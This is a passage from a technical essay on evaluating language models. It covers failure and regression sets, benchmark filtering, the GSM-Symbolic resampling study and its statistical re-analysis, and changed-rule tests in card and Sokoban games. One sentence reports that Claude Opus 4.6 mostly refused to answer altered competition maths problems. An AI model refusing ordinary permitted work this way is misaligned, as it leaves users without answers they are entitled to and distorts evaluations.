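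Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, doesn't remove the problem. An unchanged model will normally repeat its answers, but almost any retraining shifts the probabilities a little, which may flip a borderline answer from wrong to right for reasons unrelated to the fix. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, with ten random runs per question. Greedy answers switched between right and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the ten runs. Greedy scoring also missed 179 of the 425 questions that reliably changed.

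### Separating repairs from luck

One remedy is to run the model several times before selecting problems. If the example also included 100 problems that the model never solves, a single run would produce about 400 failures. If the developer kept only the problems that the model got wrong in all five of five runs, about 116 would remain, including all 100 that it never solves. An unchanged model would solve about 7% of this set by luck, compared with more than 40% of the set from a single run. However, this method discards most of the problems that the model gets wrong half the time, and users will certainly notice those. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But the two Llama versions either always or never solved more than half of the questions, so a developer will learn less from three runs about the borderline ones.

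Fresh items avoid the luck that affected which old items the model got wrong. The developer describes the failure, for example "problems that state a gravity other than 9.8", generates new problems that fit the description, and runs both the old and the new model on them. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) screened several families of problems on the model Sonnet 5. It kept a family if at least two of three trial answers were off by more than 1% and at least one by more than 5%, then drew new items with new numbers for the evaluation. As the paper acknowledges, the families were still selected for failure, so its results hold only for the families it kept. With only three trial items, luck can also strongly affect which families are kept. A model that gets half of a family's items wrong will fail at least two out of three half the time.

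The developer should also rerun the old model on the selected failures. In the original example, the old model gets 57% of them right, so a fixed model that scores 60% has barely improved. With greedy decoding, a better comparison is a model given the same amount of further training on ordinary examples, since its borderline answers will have shifted too.

To catch new errors on problems that the old model solved, the developer also needs a regression set made up of those problems. (Here "regression" has its software engineering meaning, something that used to work and no longer does, not regression to the mean.) If the old model's passes also came from a single run, some will turn into failures by chance on a second run, so the developer should rerun the old model on this set as well.

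### Failure sets and regression sets in practice

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs small deployed models with little human help. A large language model reads the logs, groups the failures, and writes new inputs to check that each weakness recurs. It then builds training data and retrains the small model. By default, the system accepts the new version only if it scores at least 96% on the failure set and makes no more than two new errors on the regression set.

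In one case, a small classifier sorted 2,999 requests from CLINC150, a public dataset, by what the user wanted, and got 453 wrong. After retraining, it got 450 of those right, along with 197 of a sample of 198 requests it had sorted correctly before. Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests and the second covers only the 453 it originally got wrong. If the sample of 198 is representative, accuracy on all the requests rose to about 99.5%. But one error in 198 is also compatible with the retrained model getting nearly 3% of its earlier successes wrong, or about 70 of 2,546.

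A more serious problem is that the system put corrected versions of the failures into the training data, so the 99.3% partly measures whether the model learned those particular corrections. The classifier had often confused requests to change the language with requests to translate something. Testing it on new requests of both kinds would show whether it had learned the distinction.

Like the regression set, the failure set was a useful safeguard. When the system added 17 examples aimed at the remaining errors, the score on the failure set fell to 98.5%, and the system went back to the earlier version.

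Atreja and colleagues did include comparison models in a separate test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The 572 held-out questions included some with typing errors, false premises and other noise. The base model scored 56.6% and the system's version 72.2%. A version trained only on ordinary clean problems scored 71.2%, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without studying any failures. The remaining point is about six questions and could easily be chance. On the noisy questions alone, the version trained on clean problems scored slightly higher, 62.6% against 61.7%. Someone who had compared the system's version only with the base model would have credited the failure analysis with a gain of more than 15 points.

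### Faulty items collect among the failures

Keeping only the questions a model fails on repeated runs tends to select those with wrong reference answers, because a good model will "fail" them consistently. One of the three errors left in the CLINC150 case was a request about today's weather that the dataset had labelled as a question about how long a replacement card takes.

Even a carefully checked benchmark can have a high proportion of faulty items. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems that engineers had already screened for flaws. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. About 59% of them had flawed tests or descriptions. Humanity's Last Exam was built from questions that leading models had failed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics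 questions and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Neither figure estimates the error rate of a whole benchmark, but both suggest that people should check the questions a model persistently fails before trying to fix the model.

### Filtering a benchmark with models

Benchmark builders also use failures on a larger scale. In adversarial filtering, they remove from an existing dataset the items that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tried this with 18 adversaries on four datasets, two of language inference and two of commonsense questions. They fine-tuned each adversary on a small part of the training data and trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations. They then removed the test items that these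 classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process.

The filtered sets were harder for nearly all the models. Most had scored between 80% and 90% on the inference dataset MNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, where chance is about 33%. The order of the models also changed from one adversary to another. This was partly to be expected, since a few lucky answers can move a model several places when scores are close together near chance. But there was also a consistent bias against models that came from the same pretrained model as the adversary, which almost always fell in the ranking and never rose. Strong adversaries also left more items on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on the most disputable labels.

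These models are now very old, but builders still filter questions with models, typically by letting a panel vote. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) showed that a model's own vote can't raise its score on the filtered set, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers that it used for voting. Suppose a panel has four members and keeps a question if fewer than two of them solve it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the question. In that case, the panel keeps the question if A fails and removes it if A succeeds, so A's vote can only keep questions that A got wrong or remove questions that A got right.

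Li measured this penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, a member of an eight-model panel scored 4.07 points lower than it would have if an outside model had replaced it. With 96 models on the panel, the loss was only 0.39 points. On the knowledge test MMLU, the penalty was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Fresh answers reduced the penalty, but members of an eight-model panel still lost 1.24 points when the panel voted on one prompt format and Li scored the models on another. If four of the eight voters came from one family of models, models from that family that hadn't voted also lost about 0.66 points relative to similar outsiders.

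The evidence from a released benchmark is less clear. MMLU-Pro removed MMLU questions that more than half of eight models had answered correctly, and later reviewed the rest. On the MMLU questions that were kept, five of the eight filter models scored an average of 1.68 points lower than comparable systems, though one of them, Yi-6B, scored slightly higher. The order changed for 261 of 2,775 pairs of systems, compared with 16 to 39 pairs on random subsets of the same size. Most of these changes were among systems scoring close to chance. Among systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than would be expected on random subsets. When Li added models descended from the filter models, 36 reversals were statistically clear. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, the family that included four of the eight filter models. Li can't separate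 the filter's effect from that of the later review, so these results are only suggestive evidence about the filter.

Selection limits what a ranking describes even when no model has voted. If a filter removes a share W of the questions, the difference between two models on the full set is

d(all) = (1 − W) × d(kept) + W × d(removed)

Suppose the filter removes 70% of the questions. If model A leads by 10 points on the remaining questions and model B leads by 5 points on the removed ones, B is ahead by half a point overall. Li also audited ten benchmarks from fields such as recommendation and link prediction, and found that seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have covered. In one of them, WN18RR, Li could restore the missing candidates and rescore the models. One of 15 pairs of models changed order on one measure of accuracy but not on another. Excluding most of a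 population doesn't necessarily change the ranking, but the kept part alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

### What selected failures can prove

It is still reasonable to look for failures. If a model fails on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and a developer needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A search guided by complaints or by an automated tool may find dozens in an afternoon. If the reference answer is right and the model gave dangerous advice, the failure is real regardless of how the developer found it. To show that the model reliably fails on that item, the developer needs new runs after selecting it, because in a large enough pool some items will fail five times in a row by luck.

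Tests made from questions that models got wrong don't measure how often a model fails. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models notice grammatical errors, using sentences that linguists wrote in 30 languages and keeping the ones that were hardest for leading models. The best of more than 50 models scored only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low scores identify real gaps in the models' grammar, but they don't show how many ordinary mistakes a model would catch. A publisher who wants to know that has to test the model on a random sample of ordinary mistakes.

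An evaluator can get both kinds of information by recording how each item entered the test. With 300 suspected failures and 700 other items, they could test all 300 and a random 70 of the rest, then count each of the 70 results ten times. This gives a fair estimate for all 1,000 items while still focusing most of the testing on the likely failures, as long as the evaluator scores new runs instead of the ones used to select the items.

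Small improvements on a heavily filtered set are hard to interpret. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) attributes the low but non-zero scores of the first models tested on it to noise in their answers, and warns that small score increases near zero are weak evidence of progress.

A test for comparing models must not depend on any one model's errors. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied whether small models repeat an action they just saw fail. It made every failed action by altering a correct one by a fixed rule, and gave all the models the same items. If it had used each model's own mistakes, each model would have faced a different test, because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes.

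## Familiar problems with new numbers

A model may answer a well-known benchmark question correctly because it saw the question and its answer during training. To check for this, an evaluator can change the numbers in the question, work out the new answer and see whether the model still gets it right. The new values are ordinary and, unlike a changed physical constant, don't contradict anything the model has learned. If accuracy falls, memorised answers are one possible reason. The best-known test of this kind led to a sweeping claim about reasoning in 2024, but later studies found several other reasons for the drop.

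### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the test set of the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K into templates. In one original question, a collection of 62 toys consists of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, so the tube must hold 14 balls. The template sets a range for each number and conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as a whole-number answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each question, 5,000 in total. To check them, they read ten variants from every template and reread any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

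They tested 25 models, ranging from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every prompt began with the same eight worked examples. Twenty-two of the models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, though the size of the drop varied widely, as these six show:

| Model | 100 originals | Variants (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
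| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding irrelevant remarks lowered it far more than either. In one problem about picking kiwis, five of them "were a bit smaller than average", and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

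Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the language models of the time were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. The plain resampling results only weakly support such a general claim, since the strongest models' scores hardly changed. For those models, the evidence comes mainly from the tests that added irrelevant remarks.

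### How much variation to expect by chance

The 5,000 variants form 50 sets, each with one variant of every question. A model's score differed from set to set, by more than 12 points between the best and worst sets for Gemma2-9B, and Mirzadeh and colleagues treated this as a sign of fragile reasoning. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that any model that sometimes makes arithmetic slips will vary in this way. If a model has a chance p of solving each of 100 independent questions, the standard deviation of its score is

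√(p(1 − p)/100)

For Llama3-8b-instruct, which averaged 74.6%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the actual figure was 2.9. It was probably lower because every set had the same mix of easy and hard templates.

The average drop needs a separate test. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 set scores with the score on the originals and treats the original score as exact, even though it comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88% of the originals right and averaged 82.1% on the variants. The t-test gives the 82.1% a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the 5.9-point gap looks far too large to be chance. But the 88% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and when we include it, the gap is less than two standard errors.

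In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who truly understands a grade-school problem will solve it practically every time, so there should be almost no chance variation to allow for. That is a reasonable standard of consistency, and the models didn't meet it. But the argument doesn't help to show that accuracy declined, because a model can solve some variants of a problem and fail others even if its average is no lower than on the originals.

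### The 2026 re-analysis

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and accounted for the templates. The 50 variants of a question are not independent evidence. For example, a model that doesn't subtract the known toys from the total will fail nearly all variants of the toy question, and a model that does will solve most of them. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent will therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

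For each language model, Długosz and colleagues fitted a mixed model, a type of regression that allows for such groups:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × variant + uₜ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a resampled one. The random intercept uₜ raises or lowers the odds of a correct answer on every question from template t, and these intercepts are modeled as normally distributed across templates. Within a template, the new names and numbers multiply the odds of a correct answer by e to the power β₁.

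Templates varied widely in difficulty. For Phi-2, the standard deviation of uₜ was 2.48. If Phi-2 had a 50% chance of answering correctly on an average template, it would have a 92% chance on a template one standard deviation easier and an 8% chance on one a standard deviation harder. To measure the uncertainty in β₁, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random with replacement, refitted the regression, and repeated this 2,000 times. They kept each template's questions together, so they did not treat those questions as independent.

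Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Eight of the drops, ranging from 6.9 to 20.3 points, were statistically significant. But 20 tests at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive even if nothing has changed. After a standard correction for this (Holm–Bonferroni), only Phi-2's drop from 60.0% to 39.7% was still significant.

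The other models may still have had a drop. If the models were independent and the variants no harder, it would be very unlikely for 19 out of 20 to score lower on the variants. But all the models answered questions from the same 100 templates, and several are versions of one another, so they aren't independent. If the original questions happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

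The rerun also casts doubt on some of the 2024 figures. In the original results, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same variant score, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Gemma-7b's drop of 24.4 points is the largest of all. Its variant score is probably a copying error, since in the rerun it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants. Other scores also differed between the two studies, by up to 22 points on the originals. Długosz and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the developers had updated some of the models' files.

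### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an evaluator pairs each original question with one variant. Pairs in which the model gets both right or both wrong reveal nothing about the size of a drop, so the calculation depends on the pairs with differing outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² d / δ²

pairs, where d is the share of pairs with differing outcomes and δ is the drop. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

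If outcomes differ in 15% of pairs, a 3-point drop means the model solves only the original in 9% of pairs and only the variant in 6%. Detecting this drop takes about 1,300 pairs. Detecting a 10-point drop, where the split is 12.5% and 2.5%, takes about 118 pairs.

With 100 pairs, the evaluator can reliably detect a drop of about 11 points. Using 50 variants of each question removes nearly all the luck from the variants' side of the comparison but none from the originals' side. If luck affects both sides about equally, the extra variants roughly halve the number of templates needed, to about 670 for a 3-point drop. With GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates, the smallest drop a test could reliably detect is still about 8 points. This fits the re-analysis, in which no drop below 6.9 points was significant. An evaluator who can run 5,000 questions would do better to write more templates and generate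 fewer variants of each.

### The variants had larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the published template for the toy problem could not produce the original question, because it draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500 and the original total is 62. To estimate the effect, they measured how accurately two models add numbers of different lengths. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges close to the original values. This 4.5-point difference is equal to most of the model's reported drop. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, so they suggest only that number size was worth checking in the others.

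Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to account for much. When they checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences accumulate over several steps. If the errors are independent, a solution with four equations has a 95.7% chance of containing no mistakes on GSM8K and a 93.4% chance on the variants, so arithmetic alone would produce a gap of more than 2 points.

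Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions and found that the variants had larger ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, the greatest distance between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that for some value, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the variants. The p-value was below 0.001, but the test treated numbers from the same template as independent, so the size of the shift is more informative.

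They then gave each question a digit load, which adds up the logarithms of its whole numbers:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

Długosz and colleagues added γ to the mixed model as a second explanation for wrong answers. The original toy problem, with the numbers 62, 31, 8 and 9, has a load of 5.1. A variant with 300 toys, 80 blocks, 40 stuffed animals and 60 rings has a load of 7.8. For Phi-2, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of success by 0.76, so moving from the original problem to this variant would roughly halve those odds.

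After this adjustment, four of the eight models with a significant drop no longer had one. The drops for Phi-2, Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B remained significant, but only Phi-2's was still significant after also correcting for multiple tests. However, a drop can lose statistical significance without becoming much smaller. New names and numbers multiplied Phi-3.5-mini's odds of a correct answer by 0.33 before the adjustment and 0.59 after it, where 1 means no effect, so larger numbers may well explain much of its drop. For Gemma-2b, the factor rose only from 0.42 to 0.49. The digit load is a rough measure, since it ignores decimals and gives 300 + 80 the same load as 300 × 80.

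### Changing the prompt

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompts, which kept the same example problems but presented their solutions differently. One reworded the steps, and another set out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two asked for a Python function, in a short or a structured form, and a computer ran it to get the answer. The table gives four of the models' accuracy on the originals, then on the variants.

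| Model | Original prompt | Reworded steps | With headings | Short Python function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 45.0% → 37.0% | 63.0% → 46.0% | 63.0% → 66.6% |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0% → 12.0% | 21.0% → 10.9% | 12.0% → 14.5% | 14.0% → 13.4% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% → 61.1% | 67.0% → 61.5% | 72.0% → 71.2% | 68.0% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 21.0% → 16.6% | 16.0% → 13.2% | 48.0% → 55.1% |

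For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant with any of the new prompts. With the structured Python prompt, it was not significant for any model.

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Its performance dropped significantly on the new problems with both prompts in ordinary language, but not significantly when Python did the arithmetic. This suggests that it could set up the new problems but miscalculated the answers. A model that had only memorised the originals could not have written correct functions for the variants.

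The other explanations are weaker. Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2b struggled to track which number belonged to which object, and that the headings helped. But its gap closed mainly because its score on the originals fell from 19% to 12%, a difference of seven questions. They attribute Gemma-2-9b's initial drop to patterns learned from training data. With the headings, however, its score rose by 10 points on the variants and 3 on the originals, whereas losing access to memorised answers should have lowered its score on the originals. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when it had to follow the new layouts in ordinary language, so its smaller gap there is little evidence about its reasoning. Długosz and colleagues present all these explanations as hypotheses and recommend testing them by examining the models' internals.

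### Searching for the hardest variants

A random sample of variants may miss the ones that a model finds hardest. LPDS, short for "logic-preserving difficulty scaling", searches for them. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, estimate a variant's difficulty by comparing the model's response with its responses to 200 other variants of the same problem that it solved. They average the model's internal activations over the whole response to get a vector H, and compute

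MD = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the same vectors for the 200 correct responses. A high value means that the response is unlike the correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response had a higher value than a right one 80% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds its own text, did no better than chance.

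The search starts from one version of a problem. In each of 15 rounds, it changes one slot at a time and keeps the 16 hardest versions found so far. By the sixth round, Llama-3.1-8B was solving none of the versions kept for a typical template. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower over all the variants tried during the search than on the original GSM8K problems, compared with 9.7% lower over the same number of random variants. The accuracy of the much larger Qwen-2.5-72B dropped by 9.0% under the search and 2.2% on random variants. Llama-3.1-70B was the most robust, dropping by only 2.3% under the search.

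Both methods draw from the same templates, so different permitted ranges can't explain the extra failures. The search could still favour the largest numbers within those ranges. Mondorf and colleagues saw mostly small arithmetic errors in moderately hard variants and badly confused reasoning in the hardest, which suggests that arithmetic is only part of the explanation.

Mondorf and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on variants it had failed, split into three groups by difficulty, and tested it on separate templates. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest group, 81.1% after the middle group and 83.0% after the hardest, so some of what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar templates. The test set had only about 15 templates, so the difference between the middle and hardest groups could easily be chance. The gap between training on the easiest and hardest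 groups was wider on the hardest third of the test items that the original model had failed, where accuracy was 36.8% and 85.7% respectively.

### Grading the severity of a change

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) started from the same 100 GSM8K questions but kept the numbers unchanged in most of the tests. Six kinds of change kept the right answer the same, and a seventh made the question unanswerable. A language model wrote altered versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates, for example because the meaning had changed. For most kinds of change, Golsefid assigned the level by measuring how much of the text differed from the original, since a request for a severe change sometimes produced a mild one.

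Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered questions. This lets us compare models of different strength. The table gives the collapse points for the changes that kept the answer the same.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | none | none | none | none |
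| Typing errors and other noise | none | none | none | 2 |
| Formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Padding with related text | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The levels are not comparable between rows, because each kind of change has its own scale. Averages over all the tests can also be misleading, because they can make failure on one kind of question look like a general collapse. O4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98% on unaltered questions to 65% at level 5, but it remained close to its original score on paraphrased, noisy and reformatted questions. Level 5 includes all the unanswerable questions with an impossible premise, and the three larger models recognised only 7–8% of those.

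Since the six answer-preserving changes keep the original numbers, a model that has memorised the answer to a question can still get the altered version right. High scores on the altered versions therefore don't rule out memorisation. Resampling the numbers is a better test for memorisation.

### Finding the cause of a drop

Similar drops in accuracy can have different causes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small open model, and by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Golikov and colleagues attribute Nemotron's drop to worse reasoning, but when they read Claude's responses, they found that it had mostly refused to answer.

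Faulty test items can also cause a drop in accuracy. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the irrelevant-remark experiment on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their version of the questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new remarks for 945 questions. At first, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant, and passed only 117. In one rejected remark, reviewers later counted three of a player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could reasonably change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0–2 points, which was not statistically significant.

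A test with 117 pairs can't rule out a small drop, but it would almost certainly have detected one as large as GPT-4o's 32-point fall in 2024. The filter is a greater source of uncertainty, because Claude Opus also judged the remarks and passed 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only weakly. A language model might also tend to reject the remarks most likely to distract language models. Still, the drop was not significant with either judge, so ambiguous wording probably explains much of the effect in the new questions.

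Resampling gives its clearest evidence about memorisation when accuracy doesn't fall. A model that relies on remembered answers should do worse on equally hard variants, so a large test with no drop suggests that memory contributes little to the original score. The evaluator should generate new variants, since GSM-Symbolic's own are public and newer models may have trained on them. When accuracy does fall, the wrong answers are worth reading for signs of recall. If a model gives the original answer of 14 to a problem about toys whose right answer is now 120, it has probably recalled the original.

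The evaluator can also write new problems that have never been online and resample their numbers in the same way. The model can't have memorised these originals, so any drop in accuracy must come from chance or from the way the evaluator made the variants. With a fine-tuned model, the evaluator can compare questions from the fine-tuning data with similar questions that were held out. Suppose new numbers lower accuracy by 12 points on the training questions and by 4 points on the held-out ones. Larger numbers or awkward wording should affect both groups about equally, so the extra 8 points are probably because the model trained on those particular questions.

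## Changed constants and changed rules

Resampling the numbers in a maths problem doesn't change the method for solving it. Another kind of test redefines something that stayed the same throughout training, such as the value of a playing card, the meaning of a plus sign or the law of gravity. A model that has learned the old definition may keep using it even when the prompt gives a new one.

### The card game GeneralPoints

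In GeneralPoints, the player gets four cards and must combine their values to make 24, using each card exactly once. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on games in which the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. They then tested it on games in which these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the rule in both cases.

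Suppose the cards are a king, a 5, a 4 and a 2. Under the training rule, the king counts as 10, and one solution is 10 + 4 + 2 × 5 = 24. Under the test rule, the king counts as 13, so the same formula gives 27 and the player needs a different one, such as 13 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 24.

The other task, V-IRL, was to follow directions through city streets. In training the model chose compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test it had to choose turns such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images. SFT and RL started from the same model, which had already been given some SFT to stabilise the format of its answers. During RL, a program checked each answer and the model could revise it. The table gives accuracy under the changed rule, measured per game for the cards and per step for the navigation.

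| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

SFT lowered accuracy in all four tests and RL raised it, hence the paper's title. The title slightly overstates RL's success in the card game, where the RL-trained model still failed about 85% of games under the new rule. The clearest result is in navigation, where accuracy fell to 1.3% after SFT. Choosing randomly among a few permitted turns would score well above that, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

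The scores alone can't confirm that. A wrong answer in the card game could mean that the model ignored the new rule, or that it used the right values and failed to reach 24. The test also changes both the rule and the range of card values. No card in training was worth more than 10, so even a model that applies the new rule correctly has to calculate with 11, 12 and 13 for the first time in this game.

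### Ignoring the rule or failing the task

Nine months later, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but the test prompts renamed them as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. For the card game, the paper added tests in which every face card counted as 5 or 7, so the rule was new but the numbers were familiar.

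They began by repeating the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. As SFT went on, accuracy under a changed rule typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. Only Qwen in the card game kept some of its accuracy.

Next, they scored rule-following separately from success. A Sokoban answer was valid if it used the commands the prompt allowed, even if the move was bad. A card answer was valid if it gave the face cards their stated values in a legal formula, even if the total wasn't 24. Early in fine-tuning, the models followed the stated rule in most answers, but the share of valid answers then dropped quickly.

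A low validity score doesn't show what the model is doing instead of following the new rule, so Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments, in which the prompt states the new rule but the scorer still applies the old one. A model that follows the new rule fails, while one that ignores it does about as well as on ordinary training problems. This is the same idea as calculating in advance what a model would answer if it kept using 9.8 for gravity, except that the scorer accepts any solution that works under the old rule.

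| Model and task | Training rule | New rule stated and scored | New rule stated, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, cards | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen, cards | 61% | 23–25% | 1% |

In the first three rows, the models solved the puzzles nearly as well as before, but by the old rule. But in the last row, Qwen scored only 1% by the old card values, so it wasn't simply using them, and its drop from 61% to about 24% must have another cause.

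Lin and colleagues blamed the training prompts. If every training prompt contains the same rule, a model can predict all the example answers without using it, and the SFT loss does not penalize this. To test this explanation, they varied the rule. In Sokoban they replaced the four commands with random words in each training example, and in the card game they used several sets of face-card values, such as 7, 8 and 9. Accuracy with unfamiliar commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and accuracy with face cards worth 5 or 7 rose to between 64% and 72%. Scores in the fake environments fell to zero. The models trained on varied prompts no longer had the failure, which is better evidence about its cause than the fake environments alone could provide.

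### Unfamiliar numbers and a fifth card

Varied prompts barely improved accuracy on the original test, in which the face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, and the table shows why. Each cell gives Qwen's accuracy and then Llama's. In the last two columns, the rule stays the same but the game is harder.

| Training | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
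|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 23%, 0% | 6%, 0% | 2%, 2% | 0%, 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 71%, 64% | 7%, 6% | 3%, 4% | 1%, 0% |
| Chain of thought, one rule | 90%, 91% | 86%, 86% | 80%, 80% | 26%, 18% |
| Chain of thought, varied rules | 93%, 93% | 89%, 89% | 84%, 82% | 29%, 23% |
| RL | 80%, 87% | 80%, 76% | 69%, 65% | 22%, 37% |

With varied rules, the answer-only models handled face cards worth 5 but not face cards worth 11 to 13. They also failed when a number from 14 to 19 appeared, even if no rule had changed. So the January test had mixed failing to read the rule with failing to calculate with unfamiliar numbers. Training on examples with a chain of thought fixed most of the calculation problem, but every model still struggled with a fifth card.

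In the card game, a chain of thought also fixed most of the first problem without varying the rules, perhaps because a model that writes out the cards' values has to look them up. This didn't work in Sokoban, where Llama with chains of thought but fixed commands solved only 21–43% of puzzles with renamed commands and still solved 32% in the fake environment. With varied commands as well, it solved at least 95% of the puzzles with renamed commands and none in the fake environment.

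Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise as well as RL if the training data are good enough, but the evidence is less clear-cut than their table suggests. Their chains of thought came from a third model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained on the same games with RL, and they kept only its correct solutions. The SFT models were therefore learning to imitate a model trained with RL. The RL comparison was also weak in places. In Sokoban, Llama reached only 43% on the training rule after RL, so its poor results on changed rules are little evidence about RL in general. For every method, Lin and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best average over these same tests, which will have raised all the scores somewhat. None of these problems affects their diagnosis of the rule-following failure.

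Tests of a fine-tuned model should therefore include a changed rule that keeps the numbers within the training range. For example, the developer of the falling-object model could choose a new g and a new height that together give a fall time typical of the training data.

### How long, on what, and with which model

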